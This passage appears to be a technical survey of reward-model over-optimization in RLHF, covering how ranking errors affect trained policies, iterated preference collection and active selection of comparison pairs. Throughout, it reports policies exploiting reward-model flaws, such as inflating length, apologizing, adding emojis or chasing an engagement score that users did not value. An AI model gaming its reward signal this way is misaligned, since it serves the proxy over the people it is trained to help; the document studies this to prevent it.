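At a KL divergence of 2.9, reversing the top tenth does about ten times as much damage as reversing everything else. At 1.3, the loss is one percentage point from reversing the top tenth and 26 from reversing the rest. Accuracy among the best answers therefore matters most when optimization is strong, and a developer who trains lightly needs a reward model that ranks ordinary answers correctly.

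### How much over-optimization the theorem explains

Reversal is the most damaging order within the top tenth because it gives the most weight to the worst responses there. Even then, the win rate approaches 90% as β shrinks, because the policy concentrates on the response with the highest learned score, which is at the 90th percentile. In general, reversing the top fraction c lowers the win rate by at most c.

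The fall during training is smaller still. With the top tenth reversed, the win rate peaks at about 92.5%, at a KL divergence of 2.3, then declines towards 90%. For other small values of c, the fall from the peak is about a quarter of c. The policy would end up worse than it started only if the reward model reversed more than the top half, although Zhang and colleagues write that the win rate "collapses" when the reward model is wrong at the top.

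A reward model that can't distinguish excellent responses from great ones would rank them at random. In that case, the win rate climbs to 95% and stays there. The scarcity of near-optimal pairs can therefore explain why gains stall, but a decline requires errors that systematically favor the worse response.

Percentiles understate how much quality users lose. If quality follows a normal distribution, a correct reward model with β at 0.02 yields responses that average about 2.2 standard deviations above the starting policy's mean. Reversing the reward model's ranking of the top tenth of responses lowers that average to about 1.4. This removes more than a third of the gain, although the win rate drops by only six percentage points.

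The most important premise is that the score depends only on quality. This rules out cases where a bad response scores as excellent because of some feature, while equally bad responses without that feature score low. Suppose that one response in a thousand has such a feature and outscores everything else, and that these responses all come from the worse half, with an average percentile of 25. The win rate is then 94% at a KL divergence of 2.9, 86% at 4.3 and 53% at 5.9, and it approaches 25% as the divergence grows. An error in one response per thousand can therefore do far more harm than reversing the order of the whole top tenth.

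The exponential in the formula applies to the learned score, not to true quality. The argument therefore supports a broader conclusion than Zhang and colleagues draw: errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most, whether those responses are excellent or terrible.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a policy changes during policy-gradient training, as well as where it ends up. This kind of training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. Errors on responses that score below the initial average are usually harmless, which agrees with the theorem. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one.

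They also identify a harmful error that the theorem doesn't cover. Giving a bad response a middling score can delay training if the starting policy produces that response much more often than the best one. Conversely, underrating a mediocre response can speed up training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. With these rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls there. If the reward model instead gives the mediocre response −1, the policy goes directly to the best one. So misjudging a good response sometimes helps, depending on how often the policy produces it.

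### What happens in training runs

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimization by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and used the other to check the results. The scores from the two reward models were close at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the policy higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

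The growing gap shows that part of the policy's score came from quirks of one reward model. But the researchers call the experiment inconclusive because the two reward models could share failures. Models trained on data with few excellent responses would probably make some of the same errors about excellent responses, and comparing their scores would not reveal those errors. The gap also doesn't show whether the overrated responses were bad or were good responses ranked in the wrong order.

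Bai and colleagues also compared the reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' choices between snapshots of the policy. The reward model predicted much larger gains than the workers' choices showed. A significant part of this gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while in the workers' tests the competing models wrote every reply. When the reward model scored the workers' conversations, its estimates came closer to the workers' preferences, so that part of the gap did not come from the reward model misranking the responses it scored.

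The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was

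gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores.

The gold model always labeled the response with the higher gold score as better, so every label was correct, even on the closest pairs. Over-optimization can therefore occur without disagreement among labelers.

Gao and colleagues also show why random error alone should not make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise has the same variance as quality, true quality rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. The observed decline must therefore have another cause, and they expected it to be mainly the proxy's failures on responses outside its training distribution.

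More recent work connects the amount of preference data to how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When the amount of data is the limit, each additional unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Making full use of a divergence of 6 instead of 3 takes about 20 times the data and raises the upper bound on the gain by 41%.

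The researchers tested this relationship with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship accounted for 97–99% of the variation in results.

Their proof shows how limited data can stop a policy from improving even without misleading features. It assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include, and a policy can do no better on average than the best response compared. The proof also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about quality, so this limit doesn't apply to a dataset they have deliberately filled with excellent responses.

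### Which kinds of accuracy predict training results

If errors on high-scoring responses matter most, a reward model's average accuracy should be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark. The optimization method also matters. Scores on the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (2025) strongly predict results in best-of-n sampling, but results in reinforcement learning also depend on whether the policy and reward model come from the same model family.

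A reward model with higher average accuracy can still produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some language models to judge pairs of stories by reasoning in writing before the verdict, and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every model size on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating.

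One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the ratings matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but that doesn't show that it is reliable on the policies' stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

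Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to fit their theory. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce that response. Across 13 reward models, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ignoring harmless errors is not enough to identify a good reward model.

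In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found much stronger relationships in mathematics. They measured how far 14 reward models' scores departed from true correctness as best-of-n sampling grew to n = 1,024, and tested which kinds of accuracy correlated with that departure.

| Test of the reward model | Share of variation in over-optimization explained |
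|---|---|
| Human-written correct solution against one wrong solution from an unaligned GPT-4 | 1–3% |
| Machine-written correct solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 60–82% |
| Machine-written correct solution against nine varied wrong ones, average over pairs | 63–85% |
| The same nine, all of which must score lower | 80–94% |

The first test is weak partly because the human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could identify them by length. The last two tests use the same solutions, and the stricter one predicts better. A reward model that usually ranks a correct solution above wrong ones can still do badly if a single wrong solution outscores it, because best-of-n sampling will select that solution.

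True reward in this experiment was correctness alone, so all correct solutions were equally good, and the experiment couldn't test whether fine distinctions among good answers matter. It shows that overrated bad answers are enough to cause over-optimization, but not how much they contribute when good answers also differ in quality.

A judge's reasons for its verdict may also matter. *R-Align* (2026) examined judges that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy correlated only weakly with training results, at 0.22 to 0.38 across three benchmarks, while a score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.947 on one of them. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may fail when the policy begins producing different answers.

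### Unfamiliar responses as a rival explanation

Many researchers attribute over-optimization to unfamiliar responses rather than to errors in fine distinctions among good ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) names extrapolation as a primary cause, because a reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data and overrates some of them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give a similar account, though they found that a little over-optimization remained even after four rounds of fresh labels.

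Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the policy may learn to write far past the point where detail helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. Anyone could see that these responses were bad without a comparison between two excellent answers.

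Bai and colleagues found a similar failure without any training against the reward model. They compared two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other gave a detailed explanation with mistakes, such as stating that there are 270 electors in total, when 270 is the number needed to win. They considered the honest response better, but their reward models strongly preferred the other. The researchers had written both responses themselves, and they suggest that the reward models may have erred because they had trained only on text from language models.

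Rare flaws are the most likely to escape correction. If one response in a thousand had a flaw that labelers could see, 100,000 random pairs would include about 200 examples, and the reward model could learn to score them lower. A flaw found in one response per million would probably not appear in those pairs at all. A policy that produced only responses with this rarer flaw, in the same relative proportions as before, would have a KL divergence of about 14 from the original policy. Bai and colleagues describe the divergence in their runs as typically below 100, and 14 is well within that range.

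The two explanations are hard to separate because training makes responses better and less familiar at the same time. Making the policy change more slowly doesn't distinguish them either, since it keeps the policy away from both kinds of error. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, written grading criteria raised accuracy on both strong and weak answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of distinguishing between near-optimal answers.

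Experts could test these explanations directly by grading the policy's highest-scoring responses at the point where true quality starts to fall. At a KL divergence of 4.3, if the reward model reversed the order of the top tenth, practically every response would still be above the starting policy's 90th percentile. In the earlier example with one flawed response in a thousand, about 18% would come from the worse half.

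Researchers could also vary quality and familiarity independently. They could search a very large sample from the starting policy for excellent responses, and collect mediocre responses in a style the reward model has never seen. If the model ranked the familiar excellent responses less accurately than their small quality gaps predict, that would suggest it has trouble with fine distinctions. Inflated scores for the unfamiliar mediocre responses would suggest that it extrapolates poorly.

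Researchers could test which error does more harm in training by giving two copies of a reward model the same number of new labels. One copy would get comparisons between excellent responses, and the other would get comparisons between good responses and bad ones that the model currently scores highly. They would then train a policy against each copy and see which policy reached higher true quality and which declined later.

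## Collecting comparisons from the improving model

To correct a reward model's errors about high-scoring responses, developers can show labelers the responses that training has begun to produce. In iterated collection, they repeat four steps:

1. Train the best policy they can against the current reward model.
2. Have people compare pairs of that policy's responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to the existing ones.
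4. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset, and train a new policy against it.

Bai and colleagues call their version "iterated online RLHF." "Online" usually means that one model keeps learning as data arrive, but they trained a new reward model and a new policy in each round. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the smallest round, in which the current policy answers one new prompt twice and a labeler picks the better answer. Developers of large models usually collect thousands of comparisons before retraining.

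### What each round adds

In the earlier example with β at 0.02, a perfect reward model produced a policy with 39% of its responses in the starting policy's best 1%. A first reward model is unlikely to be that good. Suppose it can pick out the top tenth of responses but ranks the responses within that tenth at random. About 10% of the first trained policy's responses are then in the starting policy's best 1%. If a second reward model learns the correct order from comparisons between those responses, the second policy reaches 39%.

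The table gives the expected number of pairs, out of 100,000, in which both responses meet each standard.

| Source of both responses | Starting policy's best 1% | Second policy's best 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10 | 0.004 |
| First trained policy | 990 | 0.4 |
| Second trained policy | 15,500 | 10 |

After two rounds, near-optimal pairs are about 1,500 times as common if near-optimal means as good as the starting policy's best 1% of responses. But only one in 5,000 of the starting policy's responses is as good as the second policy's best 1%, and by that higher standard near-optimal pairs are as scarce as they were at the start. They are equally scarce for any policy judged by its own best 1%, because only 1% of its responses meet that standard.

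Whether the remaining scarcity matters depends on how developers train the next policy. If they restart from the same model with the same KL penalty, the third policy will produce much the same responses as the second, and the newest comparisons will cover them well. If they instead continue from the second policy and train equally hard, 39% of the third policy's responses will come from a region where they have 10 pairs in 100,000.

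A trained policy also needs fewer generations to produce strong responses. Bai and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that their final policies did at least as well as best-of-64 sampling from the initial model. Best-of-64 sampling takes 128 generations for each pair, while a trained policy takes two. Best-of-n sampling also slowed conversations, and the researchers raised crowdworkers' pay after workers pointed this out.

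Iterated collection also lets labelers see bad responses that the reward model overrates, a benefit that doesn't depend on near-optimal pairs. Suppose a flaw was too rare to appear in the original pairs. If training spreads it to 20% of responses, 32% of pairs will contain one response with the flaw and one without it, and labelers can reject the flawed one. But if training spreads it to 99% of responses, only 2% of pairs will offer that choice, and developers would have to add responses from an earlier policy for comparison.

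### A test with equal-sized datasets

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained with the newest comparisons to those trained without them. But the newer policies also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings. For a fairer test, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial models' responses. The second policy's reward model was trained on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF models.

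Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. The researchers plotted the ratings without stating a win rate. They concluded that the gains from iteration did not come merely from more data or better settings.

As estimated earlier, the first dataset probably had about four near-optimal pairs by the initial models' standard. The best-of-n comparisons in the mixture could have added as many as about 330 more, and the RLHF comparisons could have added an unknown number. But the experiment had no policy trained only on initial and best-of-n data, so it doesn't show how much the RLHF models' responses contributed.

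The policies also trained on different prompts, because each used the prompts from its own comparisons along with machine-written ones. The second policy therefore trained on more conversations that stronger models had helped write. Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels more reliable.

After iteration, the final reward model, trained on all the data, still overpredicted the gains. The differences between training and test conversations described earlier explain only part of this discrepancy.

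Bai and colleagues also considered whether people might prefer A to B and B to C as often as two-point score gaps predict, yet prefer A to C less often than a four-point gap predicts. To check, they had the reward model pick a winner in each of the workers' comparisons and computed ratings from those picks alone. This made no significant difference, so exaggerated score gaps probably don't explain the remaining discrepancy.

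Counting how often a policy's responses get the higher reward score can also exaggerate its lead. If every response from one snapshot scored 0.5 points above its rival, that snapshot would win every comparison by score, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer it only 62% of the time.

### How laboratories refresh their data

Meta followed the same cycle for Llama 2 in 2023. The team collected comparisons from the latest chat models before training the next version, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy's responses change. Weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The team also trained each early version on the best responses sampled from the one before it, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Including the best responses from all earlier versions largely fixed this.

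Meta collected comparisons for Llama 3 over six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, but for Direct Preference Optimization it used mainly the latest batches, which better matched the current policy's responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, obtained fresh comparisons without human labelers. It paired some of the current model's responses with other models' responses and used GPT-4o to rate them.

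*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers optimized it for engagement, meaning how many people used it and how much. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and the researchers retrained the reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted annotators' choices in existing conversations. Each was trained on all batches up to the date in the first column.

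| Newest training batch | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training data ended. In a separate set of comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters, retraining raised accuracy on new batches from 50–55% to 63–67%. Retraining could not have helped this much if the new pairs had been too close for people to judge consistently.

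The table is strong evidence that preference data go out of date, but weaker evidence about near-optimal pairs. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. The product also gained image generation during this period, so the reward models may have had to learn about new kinds of responses instead of finer differences between excellent ones.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, was over-optimized. A reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a live test, engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers then decided to keep each new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.4 points,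 so this rule limits each round to a small step.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether fresh prompts help by training the same model on prompts from conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones. Compared with the older prompts, the newer ones increased engagement per active user by 10.6% and the measure of how many people engaged by 1.6%. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a reward model's predictions depend on who wrote the earlier part of a conversation.

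A policy can also copy habits from old conversations even when a new reward model doesn't reward them. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating earlier turns.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of running the cycle, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of labelers. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

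The researchers trained reward models on only the newest comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on all comparisons pooled. By the fourth round, all three approaches did much better than in the first round, when the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

By then the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so pooling probably helped mainly by providing more labels. The newest comparisons alone are better evidence that fresh responses help, because there were no more of them than in the first round, yet the policy did not collapse as it had then.

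Wolf and colleagues also varied the model from which each round of policy training started. Restarting from the original supervised model, as Bai and colleagues did, was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those policies had already over-optimized and their responses had become less varied, so a better reward model could not correct them. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model that policy had started from gave steady improvement on average, but it did not improve the worst runs.

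Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every approach. With pooled data and fresh restarts, the proxy's average score moved closer to the gold model's in each round. But the full distributions of the two models' scores moved apart again at high KL divergence, so the averages can be close even when the proxy's scores are wrong for the few responses that training will reinforce most.

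A lag between rounds may explain part of what remained. Each reward model learns from the previous policy's responses but guides a new policy that can move beyond them. The gains from each round may differ in practice, because these models were very small and human labels become less consistent as responses improve.

### Responses that grow alike

Training usually makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves labelers with less to compare. If a policy gives the same answer 70% of the time, at least 49% of random pairs will be identical. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that standard online sampling relies entirely on the policy's randomness to produce different responses. According to *DIVE* (2025), the loss of variety accumulates from round to round.

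*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own responses and, in each round, trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds, the two responses in a pair became more alike, and the gap between their scores, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. If the gap that people perceive between two close responses shrank by the same factor, finding out which one they prefer would take about 81 times as many votes.

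The researchers also prove that the update from a pair in Direct Preference Optimization shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge. To counter this, they take the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary successor to the current model and use the successor's best response as the preferred one if it scores higher than the current model's best. With a similar computing budget, these changes raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 19.7% to 29.4%.

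This remedy strengthens the training signal by pairing strong responses with weak ones, so it produces few comparisons between two excellent responses. But two excellent responses can still differ greatly. For example, one may be concise and the other thorough, so the model's representations of them don't necessarily converge.

Deploying several models at once preserves more of these comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly addressed the loss of diversity by showing workers responses from different rounds and points in training, which also let the researchers measure progress. For Llama 3, Meta compared responses from two models trained with different data and methods. If developers in the earlier example paired each response from the second policy with one from the first, about 3,900 in 100,000 pairs would contain two responses in the starting policy's best 1%. That is about a quarter as many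 as with two responses from the second policy, but four times as many as with two from the first.

Other remedies change how developers select responses from a larger pool. *DIVE* draws more responses to each question and reuses those from all earlier rounds. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects pairs for diversity as well as reward, aiming to make all high-reward responses about equally likely.

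### The cost of another round

The falling accuracy that Bai and colleagues found on newer comparisons suggests that later rounds also produce less reliable labels. Noisy labels make it harder to tell whether a new round has helped. Nie and colleagues collected three judgments on each of a set of pairs and trained a reward model on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy on single judgments from 59.0% to 60.2%, and on pairs where all three annotators agreed from 66.8% to 71.0%. Testing on unanimous pairs made the improvement easier to see but, like the filtered test sets described earlier, left out many close pairs.

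Bai and colleagues describe collecting more human feedback as potentially "slow and expensive." More rounds also require more computation, because pooling the data means retraining on every earlier comparison. If developers divide a fixed number of comparisons into five equal rounds and retrain from scratch each time, the reward models process three times as many comparisons in total as they would in a single round. With 20 rounds, they process 10.5 times as many. Each round also requires a new policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that more frequent rounds improve results but require a burdensome amount of computation. Its method updates the existing models a little at a time instead of retraining them from scratch.

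Developers can reduce labeling costs by having models generate the comparisons. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses such comparisons to update the policy and the reward model in turn, and both continued to improve in a second round. The policy did best when training combined comparisons between policies with comparisons that the original reward model had labeled. But if that reward model can't distinguish between two excellent responses, the next one won't learn to do so from its labels.

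## Choosing which pairs to label

Even after collecting responses from each new policy, developers have to choose which ones to compare. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, and developers can rarely pay for more than one or two labels per prompt. In active selection, they generate many candidates, estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each pair, and send labelers only the most uncertain pairs. They then update the reward model and select again.

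### Disagreement between reward models

A single reward model's scores don't show how much they would change if the model had been trained on different data. Developers therefore train an ensemble of several reward models that differ in their random starting weights or training samples. The models should agree on a pair of responses if the data are sufficient to determine which is better; otherwise, their predictions tend to differ.

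Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this idea to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers trained three reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

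They found that selecting pairs by disagreement led to worse performance in some tasks than choosing pairs at random. They called the rule a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the learner.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) follows Christiano and colleagues in treating each model's prediction as a vote for one clip, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favor the first clip. With three models, the variance is 2/9 if they split two to one and zero if they agree, so the rule can't rank the split pairs against each other. It also counts a model that barely favors one clip as much as a model that is certain.

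### Uncertainty that labels can remove

A reward model's prediction for a pair can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few relevant comparisons. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic, and more labels will remove it. The model can also predict 50% because the two responses are equally good. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it is irreducible because labelers will keep splitting evenly however much data the model has.

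*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) separates the two by choosing the question on which plausible models disagree most about the answer. The measure is

information from a label = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the models' predictions

Entropy is one bit for a prediction of 50% and zero for a certain one. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that for the measure to be high, the first term must be high and the second low, so the models' average prediction must be uncertain while each model's own prediction is close to certain. The table shows the measure for four pairs, using an ensemble of ten models.

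| Predicted chance that A wins | Variance of votes | Variance of predicted chances | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models 51%, five 49% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 bits |
| Five models 58%, five 42% | 0.25 | 0.0064 | 0.019 bits |
| Five models 90%, five 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| All ten models 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for each of the first three pairs, so a rule that selects pairs with averages near 50% ranks them equally. A rule that counts votes also ranks them equally. Yet a label on the 90–10 pair provides about 1,800 times as much information as one on the 51–49 pair.

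A rule that selects pairs by the variance of the models' votes can keep wasting labels on exact ties. As labels on a tie accumulate, all ten models' predictions approach 50%, but about half will still fall slightly above it and half slightly below. The variance of the votes therefore stays near its maximum, and the rule keeps requesting labels that are effectively random. A rule based on the variance of the predicted probabilities moves on to other pairs, because that variance shrinks towards zero.

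The 58–42 pair shows the difficulty with excellent answers. The models rank the two answers differently, and enough labels would settle which is better. But the gap is only about a third of a point, so each label provides about 1/29 as much information as a label on the 90–10 pair. A rule that maximizes information per label will usually leave such pairs until last.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) excludes many comparisons between near-optimal responses. The method samples 20 responses to each prompt from the current policy, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, the prompt goes to the labeler. Otherwise the ensemble supplies the label. A filter then drops any pair for which the models' average entropy exceeds 87% of the maximum, which corresponds to a predicted probability between 29% and 71% that a given response is the better one.

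If the reward models have learned the correct scores, that filter removes every pair with a gap below about 0.9 points. If quality is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, as assumed earlier, the filter would discard 47% of random pairs and 94% of near-optimal ones.

In tests, the full method used fewer labels than competing methods. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 15.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 31,500 labels, compared with 14.2% after 45,300 for SEA, the most similar earlier method. Most of the saving came from choosing prompts by disagreement. The filter made little difference until the second half of training, when the version with it did slightly better. But the labels came from a reward model that always chose the response with the higher score, even when the two scores were almost equal. Without random labels for near-ties, the experiment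 could hardly show how many labels the filter would save with human labelers.

### Behavior the policy has left behind

Even when more labels would reduce the reward model's uncertainty, they may not be worth collecting. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that choosing pairs on which reward models disagree often selects behavior that the current policy no longer produces. Labels on that behavior may improve the reward model overall but do little for the current policy.

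PEBBLE is a training method that stores past behavior and picks pairs from it by disagreement among three reward models. A study of PEBBLE found that, in three tasks, the current policy was unlikely to produce the selected behavior. The study's alternative, QPA, uses one reward model and doesn't estimate uncertainty. It picks pairs at random from the most recent behavior, which in most tasks means the latest 10 recorded runs instead of the latest 100.

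The table compares the methods on six movement tasks, scored by total reward, and three manipulation tasks, scored by success rate. The last column shows the results of training on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE (disagreement) | QPA (recent behavior) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
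| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA also outscored PEBBLE with fewer labels. On the walking task, it scored 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. On the cheetah task, QPA with 60 labels slightly outscored PEBBLE with 140.

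QPA also changes how the policy reuses recent experience and cuts each labeled clip into many shorter ones. These two changes account for part of the gains in the table. But when the researchers added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE, performance improved considerably in the three tasks they tested. Results varied widely between the five runs of each method, especially in the manipulation tasks, where the differences between methods are small. A script with access to the true reward supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how people's errors would affect the comparison.

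QPA performed worse when it chose 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole store of old behavior. The researchers argue that searching old behavior finds high-reward examples only by chance.

Language-model developers avoid this problem when they sample every candidate from the current policy. It can return when they choose candidates from a fixed dataset or from other models' responses. It probably doesn't explain Christiano and colleagues' mixed results, because their method drew clips from the policy's latest behavior.

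### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* applies active selection to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and draws every candidate from the current policy. The Google DeepMind team compared four training schemes.

| Scheme | Source of responses | Pair sent for labeling | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the labels arrive |
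| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses of 16 | Updated every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair of 16 with the greatest variance in predicted choice | Updated every 64 labels |

For the last scheme, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network adds its own adjustment to the score, so the ensemble gives 100 estimates of the probability that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. The method selects the pair, out of all 120, whose estimates have the largest variance. It therefore passes over pairs for which every network predicts a near tie.

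The information-directed scheme needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Online training with random pairs also beat offline training by a wide margin, so choosing pairs well accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. Earlier online methods improved and then collapsed. The team prevented this in its online schemes by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

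All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It turned its scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and sampled each choice from them, so close pairs produced noisy labels, unlike in the tests of AERO. But the same simulator also evaluated the final policies, so the result shows how quickly the method learns the simulator's preferences. People may be less consistent or make errors that the formula doesn't describe.

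The researchers also project a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, in which one million would match the win rate of a billion labels collected offline. They extrapolated this by fitting a curve to each scheme's win rates and extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment. Win rates rise slowly at that scale, so a small error in the curve would greatly change the projected reduction.

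Two examples show which pairs the method ranks highest. One prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the least variance is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment," and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." The other prompt asks why, according to an article, the US government restricted private holdings of gold in 1933. The two answers in the least informative pair give the same reason in almost the same words. Both answers in the most informative pair also give that reason, but one supports it with a list of background points and the other quotes the article.

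Paraphrases rank low because the reward model represents them almost identically, so each of the 100 networks gives both nearly the same score. A rule that selected pairs with predictions near 50% would have favored them. The researchers chose these examples using the reward model's initial weights, before training it on any labels. At that stage, the variance mostly reflects how differently the model represents two answers. It can reflect what the labels leave uncertain only after the model has been trained on some.

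### Wide gaps and thin coverage

Two other studies from 2026 use uncertainty estimates for different purposes. Melikidze and colleagues use them to choose pairs that probably have a large gap in quality. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues draw pairs at random and use the estimates to change how the policy trains on them.

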